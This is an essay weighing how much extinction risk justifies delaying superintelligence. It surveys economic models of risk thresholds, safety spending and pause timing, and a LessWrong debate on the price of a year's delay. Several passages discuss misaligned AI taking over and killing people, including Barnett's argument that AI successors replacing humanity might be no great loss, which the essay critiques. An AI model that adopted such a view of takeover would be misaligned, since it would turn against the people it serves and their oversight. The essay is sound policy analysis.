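With $\gamma=2$, halving mortality raises the limit on acceptable extinction risk by more than 20 percentage points, while replacing 10 percent growth with infinite consumption raises it by about two. Dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe are equal losses to the person who dies, so a lower risk of one can make up for a higher risk of the other. Extra consumption loses most of its value as people get richer, but in this model a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as a year now, apart from discounting.

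If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2 percent, Jones's formula with $\gamma=2$ implies that people should accept an extinction risk of up to 25.8 percent. Nearly all of the 29.0 percent in the table therefore comes from longer lives.

The same is true of what people lose by waiting. Again with $\gamma=2$, delaying an AI that is certain to be safe by a year lowers total well-being by about 0.2 percent if the AI would only raise growth to 10 percent, 0.5 percent if it would only halve mortality, and about 0.6 percent if it would do both. Lower mortality thus accounts for roughly three-quarters of the loss, even though the assumed growth rate is far above most forecasts. At least for people who are already comfortable, GDP growth is a weaker argument for accelerating AI than medical progress.

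The argument also depends on the medical forecast. In Jones's model, mortality halves on the day people start using AI, although new treatments take many years to reduce deaths. If mortality instead halves after 20 years, the limit with 10 percent growth falls only from 29 to about 23 percent. The limit would fall much further if ordinary medicine or existing AI models could achieve most of the same reduction in mortality, because people would then live longer without taking the risk.

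Jones also tries giving the future more weight. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. With infinite consumption and $\gamma=2$, the limit drops from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. But if AI halves mortality, lowering the discount rate raises the limit from 30 to 91 percent, because later generations would live longer too. The 91 percent depends on births continuing at the same rate while fewer people die, so the population grows faster forever. In Jones's simpler example, the same number of people are born each year. Doubling the length of their lives eventually doubles the population, and someone who counts all lives equally should still accept a risk of up to 50 percent.

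### Why another model accepts so little risk

Growiec and Prettner reach far more cautious conclusions with a similar model. They consider AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people and takes over the important decisions. In their main case, $\gamma$ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent, and AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year. The table shows when developing such AI would be better than doing without it.

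| When extinction would come | Condition for developing AI |
| --- | --- |
| Immediately, if at all | Probability below 0.28% |
| Certainly, at a known later date | At least 196 years after AI takes over |
| After 50 years, if people cannot correct the AI's goals | Probability below 1.2% |
| At any time, with a risk that rises as consumption grows | Never |

The third row also includes a 0.003 percent risk of immediate extinction. Distinguishing immediate from later extinction is a useful addition to Jones's model, because an AI system could behave well at first and become dangerous as its goals or circumstances change.

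However, the 0.28 percent limit is much too low to use as a guide. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of what a person needs to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. For an American who consumes $40,000 a year, the minimum would be less than a dollar a year. Well-being in their model is zero at that minimum, so life today looks extremely good compared with anything more money could add. With $\gamma=1.5$, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million for this American. Replacing 430 with Jones's value of 6, and changing nothing else, raises the highest acceptable immediate risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

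Logarithmic utility is less sensitive to this choice. With it, Growiec and Prettner's limit for an immediate risk is 45 percent, and using Jones's value of life would raise that to 59 percent. Growiec and Prettner also calculate that people should give up 87.5 percent of their consumption in every future year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds, because with consumption growing by 30 percent a year, people who made it would be only about seven years behind.

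The same equations can be used to calculate how long people should be willing to wait to remove the whole 10 percent risk. The limit is about eight years with logarithmic utility, or about six with Jones's value of life. The calculation leaves out longer lives, and including them would shorten the acceptable wait.

### Paying with money instead of time

People can also try to make AI safer by spending more on safety research while development continues. As a benchmark, Jones (2025) uses the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP, mostly by limiting economic activity, in response to a disease that would kill roughly 0.3 percent of people. A 1 percent risk of death would justify giving up more. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

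Jones's model compares the money spent on research to reduce the risk with the lives that research is expected to save. In the main case, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone about ten years from now, and research can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones calculates that people should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It is at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, where the risk is very small or research does little to reduce it.

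These results give no weight to future generations. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the average rises to 18.4 percent. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones says the right amount is at least 1 percent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

The percentages are too high given the paper's own estimate of the value of life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of income and lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point. Jones values the life people would have left after those ten years at about 120 years of consumption, so the reduction is worth 0.4 years of consumption, a quarter of its cost. The mistake seems to come from mixed units, since the model sets income to 1 per decade when calculating spending but to 1 per year when calculating the value of life.

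If both are measured in years, the best spending in the main case is zero, and 15.8 percent is the best spending for a risk of 10 percent instead of 1 percent. By a rough calculation, the average across the simulations falls from 8.1 percent to less than 1 percent of GDP. Jones's broader conclusion that people spend too little may well still hold. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. Even 0.1 percent of US GDP would be about $31 billion, and the first few billion dollars could easily do more good per dollar than Jones assumes.

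His simpler calculation doesn't depend on the model. If avoiding a 1 percent risk is worth $100,000 to each person, then reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $10,000, about 12 percent of a year's GDP per person. That amount is the same whether people pay through taxes or through income that arrives later. So anyone who thinks it reasonable to spend several percent of GDP on AI safety should also be willing to lose several percent of income through a delay that reduces the risk by the same amount.

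But a delay also postpones medical advances, while spending on safety does not. Spending is therefore better than delay if it can make AI equally safe. It may not be able to. Growiec and Prettner mention an estimate that only about 400 people worldwide were working on AI alignment in 2022, and a government offering $300 billion a year could not produce thousands of experienced researchers within months. Some research also has to wait for the results of earlier research. Delay becomes more attractive when safety researchers need more time and already have as much money as they can use.

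Moving computing power to safety research could also reduce the risk. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that takes some of this computing power from serving customers, mostly early on, without delaying any new capability. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. If full-speed development instead has a 25 percent risk, the same measure reduces it to 14 percent. These figures come from a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, so they illustrate the trade-off and are not forecasts. The remaining risk in both cases is also far above what Jones would accept with $\gamma=2$, and in the first case this would be true even if AI halved mortality.

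### The value of waiting to learn

Waiting can be worthwhile even if it does nothing to make the technology safer, because people may find out how dangerous it is before they commit to it. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 100 if it is safe and an irreversible loss of 1,000 if it is dangerous, and that the chance of danger is 5 percent. Using it now has an expected value of

$$0.95\times 100-0.05\times 1000=45.$$

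Now suppose that waiting a year reduces the value of everything that follows by 3 percent, but research during the year would reveal whether the technology is dangerous. People would then use it only if it was safe, and the expected value of waiting would be $0.95\times 97\approx 92$, about twice that of going ahead immediately. If the research revealed nothing, waiting would be worth slightly less than 44, so it would be better to go ahead. If the technology is dangerous, even a 3 percent chance of discovering this in time is enough to make the year worthwhile.

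Waiting works this well only if the loss is irreversible. If people could undo the harm, they could start using the technology now and stop when something went wrong. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) study a whole economy that learns about a technology's risks over time, and find that it should adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. They also find, surprisingly, that a technology that promises faster growth can call for slower adoption if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. Delaying a more productive technology postpones more benefits, but the technology can also do more damage if people spread it everywhere before they understand it.

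Gans argues the opposite in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. If regulators learn about harms mainly by seeing people use AI, faster adoption reveals problems sooner and gives regulators a chance to respond. In the example above, they would learn nothing from a year in which nobody used the technology.

Gans's argument is convincing for harms that people can notice and correct, such as biased hiring software or bad medical advice, but nobody could learn from an extinction. People can still learn from the smaller failures of weaker systems, and Amodei's view that a slowdown would have been premature in 2023 relies partly on this kind of argument. The case for waiting is therefore strongest just before an irreversible step, provided people can still study the systems they have.

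Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines both kinds of learning. In their model, a company knows more than the regulator and may care too little about harm to others. They show that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up the technology in each period. The regulator raises the cap as evidence of safety comes in and holds it steady if the evidence is bad. The adaptive limit is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

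In an extension, Koh and Sanguanmoo let people make a dangerous technology safe during the wait. They assume this gets no easier, and perhaps gets harder, as the technology advances. That favours slowing down early. Bostrom instead assumes that researchers learn fastest once they have the dangerous system itself, which favours a late pause. The evidence so far doesn't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

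### A delay that lowers the risk

Jones's limits apply to a fixed risk, so they leave out the main purpose of a slowdown, which is to lower that risk. Jones acknowledges this at the end of *The A.I. Dilemma*, where he writes that it may be best to delay using AI until nobody can lower the risk any further, and to apply calculations like his then.

Adding a falling risk to his second model can change the best choice from using AI now to waiting. Suppose that AI would raise growth to 10 percent and halve mortality, that $\gamma=2$, and that the risk of extinction is 20 percent today. This is below the limit of 29 percent, so using AI now is better than never using it. But if safety research reduces the risk by 10 percent a year, waiting about 13 years is better still, because the risk will have fallen to about 5 percent. If AI would raise growth but not reduce mortality, the best wait is about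 30 years, until the risk is below 1 percent. If AI would do both but research reduces the risk by only 1 percent a year, it is best not to wait at all.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, also by Gan, works out how a company might use a delay of up to a year. The company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. Because computing power quadruples in a year, a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power for capability research, instead of half. If the rest also goes into safety research, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent at full speed to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years.

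That trade looks very favourable, but customers lose all AI services for the first two years, which would be much worse for a hospital or business that already relies on AI than waiting for a better model. The plan also works only if safety research is productive enough. In the paper's scenario, putting all computing power into safety research halves the danger every 2.9 months, a rate fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgements. If the true productivity is less than 57 percent of that, no plan can keep the danger below the paper's monthly limit without delaying AI by more than a year. At the full rate, the plan of this kind with the smallest loss starts with only 7.5 months of safety research and gives up 4.1 percent of AI services over five years.

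These models also tend to assume that stopping technological development is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that if dangerous technologies already exist, faster development can lower the total risk. It may bring protective technologies sooner, and it makes people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. In their model, the growth rate that minimises the risk is usually above zero and may be high. This is a good argument against stopping all technological progress, but it is less persuasive against slowing only frontier AI, because work on vaccines and safer reactors could continue, as could ordinary economic growth.

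Competition between AI companies can keep a delay from lowering the risk at all. Jones tells Gilson that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has reason to race whatever the others do. But in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies and find that once the danger is high enough, each prefers to stop if the other stops too. If each can immediately see whether the other has stopped, and each knows the other is rational, they stop before the technology passes a definite level. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may keep going until disaster is certain, even though each would have preferred to stop together. A company that stopped alone would make its own customers wait for better AI while its rival kept adding to the danger.

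## Counting future generations and pricing a year of delay

Most of the people who could ever live have not been born, and the models so far give them little or no weight. Counting them makes an existential catastrophe a far greater loss. It also seems to make delay a far greater loss, because enormous numbers of people might already be living if humanity had more advanced technology.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

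Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly $10^{13}$ stars. Bostrom takes estimates that very advanced machines could get $10^{42}$ computing operations per second out of each star, and that simulating a human mind needs about $10^{17}$. The supercluster could then support

$$\frac{10^{13}\times 10^{42}}{10^{17}}=10^{38}$$

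minds at once. If each lives for a century, a century's delay costs $10^{38}$ lives, or very roughly $10^{29}$ a second. Some readers will doubt that anyone can simulate a mind, so Bostrom also gives a figure for biological people. With 10 billion of them around each star, a second's delay still costs more than 10 trillion lives.

Bostrom concludes from this that lowering the risk of extinction matters more than hurrying. A delay loses only the lives that people would have lived during it, while extinction loses all future lives. If the settled galaxies would stay habitable for a billion years, starting 10 million years late would lose 1 percent of that time, which equals the expected loss from a one-percentage-point chance of never starting. A one-year delay would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

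The huge populations make no difference to this result, because they multiply both losses equally. One percentage point is worth 10 million years whether the future contains $10^{38}$ minds or 10 billion people on a single planet. What matters is how long the future lasts compared with the delay. (Many writers now use Bostrom's title for what extinction would cost. *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the term, suggests calling that "astronomical stakes" and keeping "waste" for the cost of delay.)

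The calculation assumes that lives count equally no matter when people live them. Bostrom allows for some discounting, but the figure of 10 million years does not hold at an ordinary discount rate. If each year counts for 1 percent less than the year before, delaying the whole future by a year reduces its value by 1 percent, so lowering risk by one percentage point justifies only one year of delay.

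It also assumes that humanity has a very long future once it gets through the present dangers. The forum post *Summary: High risk, low reward* outlines an objection by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that the future can be astronomically valuable only if we are living in a "time of perils", a fairly short period of high risk followed by a very long period of low risk. If the chance of extinction instead stays at 20 percent in every century, humanity can expect to last about 450 more years. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, extinction would then prevent some 58 billion future lives as well as end the 8 billion present ones. A year of delay that resulted in 62 million deaths would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. That is a million times Bostrom's figure, but only an eighth of the reduction needed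 if future people did not count.

A reader of Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* replies that even a short future could be immensely valuable. A civilisation that used a decent share of the sun's energy might produce more than a billion times as much value per century as ours does. That would make present deaths negligible again, but only if value rises roughly in proportion to energy, which is a strong assumption.

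### The danger of waiting

Nobody could wait 10 million years, because something else would almost certainly kill everyone first. For someone who gives future generations full weight, this background risk is the main drawback of delay. People who die of cancer in the meantime still matter, but they are a tiny fraction of everyone who might live.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares the existential risk that delaying AI adds with the risk it removes, using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord. Asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics together have about a 0.3 percent chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe, or 0.003 percent a year. The paper's guesses are that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing one, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by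 about one percentage point. On these figures, a year of delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

The paper's conclusion that humanity could wait a thousand years without much risk building up doesn't follow from its own numbers. Researchers would finish the job in the first 50 years, and the remaining 950 would add about three percentage points of risk with no benefit.

The dangers from new technologies are a better reason to hurry. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other future dangers, excluding AI, add up to about 8 percent this century. Spread evenly, that is about 0.09 percent a year, so one percentage point of risk accumulates in 11 years instead of 300.

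To find the best time to launch superintelligence, let $\beta$ be the yearly background risk and $P(t)$ the risk from AI if people launch it after $t$ years. The chance that humanity survives both is

$$S(t)=e^{-\beta t}\,\bigl(1-P(t)\bigr),$$

and waiting raises it as long as

$$-P'(t)>\beta\,\bigl(1-P(t)\bigr).$$

Under this rule, people should wait as long as the risk from AI falls faster than background risk builds up. The rule has the same form as the one for people alive today, with background risk in place of each person's chance of dying. The table assumes that the risk from AI falls by 10 percent a year.

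| Background risk per year | Launch when AI risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.003% | 0.03% | 62 years | 71 years |
| 0.09% | 0.8% | 30 years | 39 years |
| 1% | 8.7% | 8 years | 17 years |

So people who care most about the far future should still be willing to wait decades, unless the world is much more dangerous than Ord thinks. But a steady 10 percent a year for 60 years is a generous assumption. If safety research stalls, the wait should end once the yearly gains from waiting drop below the background risk.

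Safe superintelligence might also protect people from other dangers, for example by detecting engineered viruses or deflecting asteroids. If it comes first, humanity has to survive only the risk from AI, rather than the risks from other dangerous technologies as well. Suppose those technologies carry a risk of 8 percent and AI carries one of 20 percent today. Launching AI now gives humanity an 80 percent chance of survival. Waiting until the other dangers have passed gives it a 90 percent chance if safety research cuts the AI risk to 2 percent, but only 75 percent if research cuts it to 18 percent. Getting AI first is therefore a good plan only if the extra time would do little for safety. Another option, which the 2022 paper favors, is to slow down the other dangerous technologies.

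Trammell and Aschenbrenner point to a related danger of slower progress, which is spending longer at each level of technology. If today's AI models give terrorists a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and stronger models would bring a defence, five more years with today's models add about half a percentage point of risk. The increase would be smaller if work on vaccines and other defences continued.

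Background risk should include the loss of good governance, which a disaster could cause without killing everyone. A war between great powers, or just a collapse in relations between them, could end the cooperation that made a slowdown possible. Companies or armies might then build superintelligence in a hurry, with less oversight than if nobody had waited. The risk of losing good governance is harder to estimate than the risk from asteroids and probably much larger.

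### What a year must buy for people alive today

The harm a year's delay would do came up in a LessWrong discussion of Katja Grace's *Winning the power to lose* (2025). Grace had argued that accelerationists and their opponents mostly want the same things and disagree about the facts, so whichever side is wrong about the danger gains nothing by getting its way. Matthew Barnett, who leans towards acceleration, replied that the two sides also disagree about values, such as how bad it is if our ageing parents die because a slowdown delayed the medicine that would have saved them.

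Another participant, Logan Riggs, estimated that about 1 percent of people die every year, so a year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. With the actual death rate, the threshold is about 0.75 points. This assumes that AI would save everyone who dies during the delay, that a catastrophe would kill everyone, and that each death counts the same. Michael Dickens pointed out that the calculation also leaves out the unborn, and Riggs agreed that counting them would lower the threshold drastically.

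Counting years of life can also lower it. Suppose the average person has 40 years left, and AI medicine would add $g$ years to every life. People who die during the delay miss those $g$ years, while a catastrophe takes $40+g$ years from everyone. If $m$ is the share of people who die each year, the break-even risk reduction is

$$\Delta p^{*}=m\,\frac{g}{40+g}.$$

With $m$ at 0.75 percent, this comes to 0.15 percentage points if AI adds 10 years to people's lives and 0.38 points if it adds 40. It gets close to 0.75 points only if AI adds centuries. The figure also depends on whose lives people care about. Riggs notes that parents who cared mostly about their young children should accept a year's delay for a reduction of 0.1 points, or possibly even 0.02, because children rarely die.

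The formula works best when AI is already fairly safe. If it isn't, delay has a further benefit. Another participant, J Bostock, pointed out that even if a delay only postpones a catastrophe, everyone lives a little longer. Barnett answered that AI, unlike an asteroid, could also save lives. Who is right depends on how many lives AI would save and for how long. If AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, a year's delay gives the average person an extra 0.1 years of life. If AI would otherwise have added 10 years to people's lives, the average person loses only about 0.07 years from the delay, so it is worthwhile even if nobody makes AI any safer. If AI would have added 1,360 years, the average person loses about nine years, far more than the 0.1 years gained.

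### From one percent to 0.002 percent

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave much lower figures in the same discussion. Taking everything into account, he would accept about 0.1 percentage points of existential risk to avoid a year of delay. If the only harm from delay were that people die in the meantime, he would accept 0.002 percentage points.

The share of people who die each year is about 375 times the second figure, so Greenblatt is treating an existential catastrophe as about 375 times as bad as the death of everyone alive. That makes sense only if future generations count for a great deal. Someone who took *Astronomical Waste* literally would set the figure far lower. Greenblatt, who calls himself mostly a longtermist (someone who gives great weight to the far future), writes that he also gave some weight to common-sense ethics.

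Nearly all of the 0.1 points comes from background risk. Greenblatt imagines that the US government is already taking strong action to make AI safe. He puts the chance of a shock that would disrupt that effort at around 1 percent a year, and he sees a substantial chance that such a shock would make AI much more dangerous. If the shock raised the probability of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, for example, a year of waiting would add 0.1 points on average.

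Oliver Habryka thought 0.1 points was far too much risk for society to accept. He would be extremely surprised if any government knowingly accepted a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction to get advanced AI a year sooner, and guessed that society would endorse something closer to 0.01 points. Greenblatt replied that governments seem to accept large risks from nuclear weapons that they could reduce at some cost. But they disagreed mostly because they were answering different questions. Greenblatt's figure included outside shocks, which Habryka had left out. Once Greenblatt explained this, Habryka agreed that the figure made sense.

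Barnett thought common sense was closer to 1 point than to 0.1, judging by how people behave. They spend vastly more on health care than on preventing extinction, their governments run up debts, and they are having fewer children. A reader of Bostrom's 2026 paper made a similar case, adding that people keep choosing cheap fossil fuels despite concern about the climate.

Greenblatt objected that by this standard people don't care much about dying of old age either, since they spend even less on research into ageing. He suggested starting from the death rate of Americans in their thirties, about 0.25 percent, and halving it because people care more about children. That gives roughly 0.1 percentage points. Barnett answered that much of ordinary medicine aims to keep old people alive, and Greenblatt partly conceded this.

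Spending is poor evidence of how much people care about preventing extinction. A person who buys heart medicine gets the whole benefit, but one who pays to prevent extinction gets only a tiny share of it, so people would spend too little on it even if they cared a lot. Falling birth rates don't show much either, because a couple who want one child instead of three may care just as much that the child lives.

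One objection to a price of 1 percentage point is that people who accepted a 1 percent chance of extinction every year would have only a 37 percent chance of surviving for 100 years. The table shows the same calculation for the other prices.

| What counts | Price of a year's delay, in percentage points | Chance of extinction if people accept this risk every year for a century |
| --- | --- | --- |
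| Riggs's rounded death rate | 1 | 63% |
| Actual death rate | 0.75 | 53% |
| Years of life, if AI adds 40 | 0.38 | 31% |
| Years of life, if AI adds 10 | 0.15 | 14% |
| Greenblatt, including outside shocks | 0.1 | 10% |
| Habryka's guess at what society would endorse | 0.01 | 1% |
| Greenblatt, deaths alone | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| Bostrom in 2003, no background risk | 0.0000001 | Almost zero |

But people launch superintelligence once, not every year. If it goes well, few people die afterwards, so there is no reason to take the same risk again. The objection works better against accepting such risks as a general rule. If each new technology saved 1 percent of humanity at a 1 percent risk of extinction, every generation that counted only its own members could reasonably accept the risk, and humanity would soon go extinct.

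### If AI carried on without us

Even someone who gives the far future full weight might not want to delay AI, according to Barnett. His argument has five steps.

1. A tiny fall in the risk of extinction outweighs a long delay only if extinction would destroy nearly all future value.
2. An asteroid could do that by leaving no civilisation behind, but AIs that took over from humans could go on to build one and spread it across the galaxy.
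3. An impartial utilitarian cares about everyone's welfare, whether they are made of flesh or silicon, so the AIs' lives would count too.
4. Nobody has good evidence that an AI civilisation would be worth less than a human one.
5. A takeover would therefore be a disaster mainly for the people alive at the time, and those people also have a great deal to gain from getting AI sooner.

If that is right, the case for delay can no longer rely on astronomical stakes and depends instead on the risks and benefits for people alive today. Barnett thinks that anyone who puts the risk of extinction below about 15 percent has good personal reasons to want faster AI. He suspects that many people who favour delay on utilitarian grounds really just want the human species to continue.

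The second step is reasonable, because an AI able to defeat humanity could presumably run mines and power stations without us. The third depends on what makes a life matter. Barnett, a preference utilitarian, wants to satisfy preferences, and he thinks complex AIs with long-term goals would very likely count, however bizarre those goals looked to us. Many people think instead that only conscious beings can be well or badly off. Barnett replies that many people who worry about AI accept theories on which a computer could be conscious. That's true, but even if some computers could be conscious, the ones that took over might not be.

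The fourth step is the weakest. Critics object that a lack of evidence for a difference is not evidence that the two civilisations are equally valuable. Greenblatt argues that even a preference utilitarian should expect enormous differences between possible futures. A universe run by an AI that only wants paperclips might have some value, but other universes could easily be worth many times more. Others say that AIs would probably not care about the things we care about, so the future would be worse by our values. Barnett asks whose values these are, since people disagree with each other too, and asks his critics how the argument would sound if "North American values" replaced "human values". It does sound worse, but North Americans at least share love, pain and boredom with everyone else, and an AI might share none of them.

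Barnett's argument also works only if the two civilisations are almost exactly equal in value. Let $w$ be the expected value of an AI civilisation as a share of the value of a human one. A takeover then destroys a share $1-w$ of the future's value. If $w$ is 0.9, the loss is still astronomical, and the break-even figure from *Astronomical Waste* rises only from a ten-millionth of a percentage point to a millionth. If $w$ is 1.1, a takeover would be astronomically good. Barnett recommends suspending judgement, but someone who has no idea what $w$ is can't treat the stakes as small. That person has a reason to wait, because people can still hand over to AI successors if they later find out that the successors would be better, but they can't reverse a takeover that has killed them.

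Barnett also compares an AI takeover to the ordinary way one generation dies and another replaces it. But parents usually die of old age after raising their children, and their children do not normally kill them. This difference doesn't refute him, because he accepts that a takeover that killed everyone would be terrible for its victims. But it makes the comparison a poor guide to how most people would feel about a takeover.

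Some of his critics accept his diagnosis. They want human civilisation to continue, and they don't mind if that preference isn't utilitarian. This is reasonable, but it doesn't by itself justify Bostrom's 10 million years, because someone can want humanity to survive without valuing its survival a billion times as much as the next year of everyone's lives.

### How much risk a slowdown would remove

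Barnett and Greenblatt give similar estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction in the next 30 years, about 4 percent and about 6 percent respectively. But Greenblatt also thinks there is about a 30 percent chance that misaligned AI will take over, and that a takeover would kill half of humanity on average. They disagree much more about whether a slowdown would help than about the risk of extinction.

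Barnett doubts that even a long, well-timed delay would cut the risk by more than a tiny amount. He thinks safety researchers learn as companies develop AI, people use it and problems come to light, and that a pause would interrupt this cycle. He also thinks the theoretical safety research popular on LessWrong has done almost nothing to make existing AI safe. Greenblatt answered that the site has largely moved on from such research. By his count, about seven of its 32 most popular AI posts of 2024 presented experimental work, and none presented theoretical research. The popularity of these posts doesn't show that the experiments made AI safer, but the poor record of theoretical research is little evidence against experimental research.

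Greenblatt thinks a well-timed slowdown of five years or less could halve the risk. He would start it when AI systems can do all the work of safety researchers, and would hold back only their general abilities. Companies could still make models cheaper and find new uses for them, so much of Barnett's cycle would continue. Without a slowdown, Greenblatt thinks AI might go from automating AI research to far surpassing humans in less than a year, perhaps under four months. People would then have little time to learn from one system before the next arrived, which would also break the cycle.

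He illustrates this with a two-year pause. By default, developers might have a few months at the critical stage and spend around 7 percent of their effort on alignment. With the pause, they could have two years and spend 70 percent. That is about ten times as long with ten times the share of effort, or a hundredfold increase. If each doubling of effort cut the risk by about 10 percent, the whole increase would halve it. A 10 percent cut per doubling seems modest, but more effort doesn't help with some problems, and nobody knows whether aligning superintelligence is one of them.

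The timing may matter more than the length. In a forum comment, Davidson estimates that a pause could plausibly do ten times as much good once AI is capable enough to help substantially with the problems, and says he would prefer an international pause in two years to one now. He accepts that arguing about the perfect moment could make any pause less likely. Greenblatt expects a two-year pause to cut the risk of takeover by a half, or perhaps a third, which is not far from his estimate for five years. Taken literally, these figures imply that most of the benefit of a five-year pause comes from its first two years.

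With Barnett's 4 percent risk of extinction, a five-year slowdown that halved the risk would remove two percentage points, or 0.4 points a year. Someone who expects AI to end nearly all deaths would need a reduction of 0.75 points to justify each year of delay, so Barnett could accept Greenblatt's estimate and still oppose the slowdown. But 0.4 points is well above the 0.15 needed by someone who expects AI to add only 10 years to people's lives. With Greenblatt's figures, expected deaths from a takeover are 15 percent of humanity, and halving them saves 1.5 points a year, twice the highest threshold based on actual death rates. These are averages, and the fifth year could easily fall short of the threshold even if the first far exceeds it.

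Some evidence bears on this dispute, though none of it measures how much risk a year of research removes. The recent acceleration that Amodei describes makes Greenblatt's fast scenario more likely, but it is weaker evidence about whether researchers could use the extra time well. A better test of that would be whether safety methods developed on one generation of models still work on the next, more capable one. If they usually do, researchers could make lasting progress even during an early slowdown. If they usually fail, most of the useful work has to wait until the dangerous systems exist, and a slowdown that ends before then would remove little risk.

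## Who bears the cost and who may decide

People's interests in when advanced AI is launched conflict, and averaging over everyone obscures this. People who are likely to die soon lose the most from a slowdown, while people with long lives ahead of them lose the most in a catastrophe. No launch date is best for everyone, so somebody has to decide whose interests count for more.

### Three people and a three-year delay

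Take a healthy ten-year-old, an 80-year-old in a rich country and a patient with a terminal illness. Their chances of dying within a year are very roughly 0.01, 5 and 50 percent. Suppose that launching superintelligence today has a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, that a three-year delay would cut this to 10 percent, and that a successful launch would immediately cure all three and give them very long lives. If $d$ is a person's chance of dying during the delay, and the risk of catastrophe falls from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the delay improves that person's chance of getting the long life if

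$$(1-d)(1-p_1)>1-p_0.$$

| Person | Chance of dying during the delay | Chance of the long life, launching now | Chance of the long life, after the delay | Fall in risk needed to justify the delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten-year-old | 0.03% | 80% | 90% | 0.02 points |
| 80-year-old | 14% | 80% | 77% | 13 points |
| Terminally ill patient | 87.5% | 80% | 11% | None is enough |

The patient would lose even if the delay made AI perfectly safe. In this model, people can gain from a delay only if today's risk of catastrophe is higher than their own chance of dying while they wait. If the delay cuts that risk from 20 to 10 percent, people gain if their yearly risk of death is below about 4 percent, a level that people in rich countries reach in their late seventies. Most people would therefore gain from this delay, but none would gain nearly as much as the patient would lose.

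The patient's interest in speed is weaker if cures take time. If a cure reaches patients five years after the launch, this patient has only a 3 percent chance of living that long, even without a delay. Many people who are dying today would die whether or not AI is slowed.

For the 80-year-old, whether waiting is better depends heavily on whether AI cures ageing. Suppose AI adds only ten years to each life, and the 80-year-old would otherwise have nine left. Launching today then gives an 80 percent chance of 19 more years, or 15.2 years on average. Delaying gives an average of about 16.1 years, because the nine years a catastrophe would take matter more when AI adds only ten. So even very old people might do better by waiting if AI's medical benefits are modest.

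### Extra weight for the worse off

Many philosophers and economists think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off. Bostrom argues that this view, called prioritarianism, favours launching earlier than his main models recommend. Old, sick or poor people have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. The old and sick are also less able to wait for better odds.

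Bostrom finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live, on average, than people in rich countries. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in remaining years among people now alive is considerably smaller, because poor countries have younger populations.

He doesn't estimate how much extra weight the worse off should get, and the amount makes a big difference. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 93 face the child's risk of dying, six face the 80-year-old's and one is terminally ill. About 0.8 percent of them would die each year, close to the world's actual rate. If the three-year delay cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 10 percent, the 93 healthy people together gain almost 11 times as much as the other seven lose. A prioritarian would have to count the interests of those seven almost 11 times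 as heavily to oppose the delay. NICE, the body that assesses new treatments for England's health service, multiplies health gains by at most 1.7 for severe illness in its standard appraisals.

But if the delay cuts the risk only from 20 to 18 percent, the healthy people gain 1.4 times as much as the others lose, and giving the others' losses a weight of 1.5 reverses the decision. Priority for the worse off can therefore decide a close case, but it's unlikely to outweigh a large improvement in safety.

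### What makes someone worse off

It isn't obvious whether an 80-year-old or a child is worse off, because the 80-year-old has little time left but has already had a long life. Bostrom considers four answers.

| Who is worse off | Effect of giving them priority |
| --- | --- |
| People with fewer years left | Earlier launch |
| People who have lived fewer years so far | Later launch |
| People whose lives will be shorter in total | Earlier launch in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
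| People who will die before about 70 | Much later launch |

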